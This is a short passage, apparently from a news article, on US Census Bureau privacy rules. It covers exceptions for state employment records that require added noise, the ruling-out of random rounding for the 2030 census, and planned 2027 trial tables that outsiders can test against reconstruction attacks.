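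The rules have exceptions. About a dozen states supply employment records on condition that the Bureau adds noise, and those products will stay the same until the agreements change. Researchers can still use noise in papers that carry a disclaimer. The Bureau may also round figures up or down at random, which leaves an attacker less certain, but Hart reports that the Bureau has ruled this out for the 2030 census.

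As of December 2026, nobody outside the Census Bureau can say how well the new protections will resist a reconstruction attack. The Bureau plans to publish trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027, with a simulated version of the confidential file, so that outsiders can attack the tables and count how many of their candidates are correct. A later administration could revoke the order before the census.
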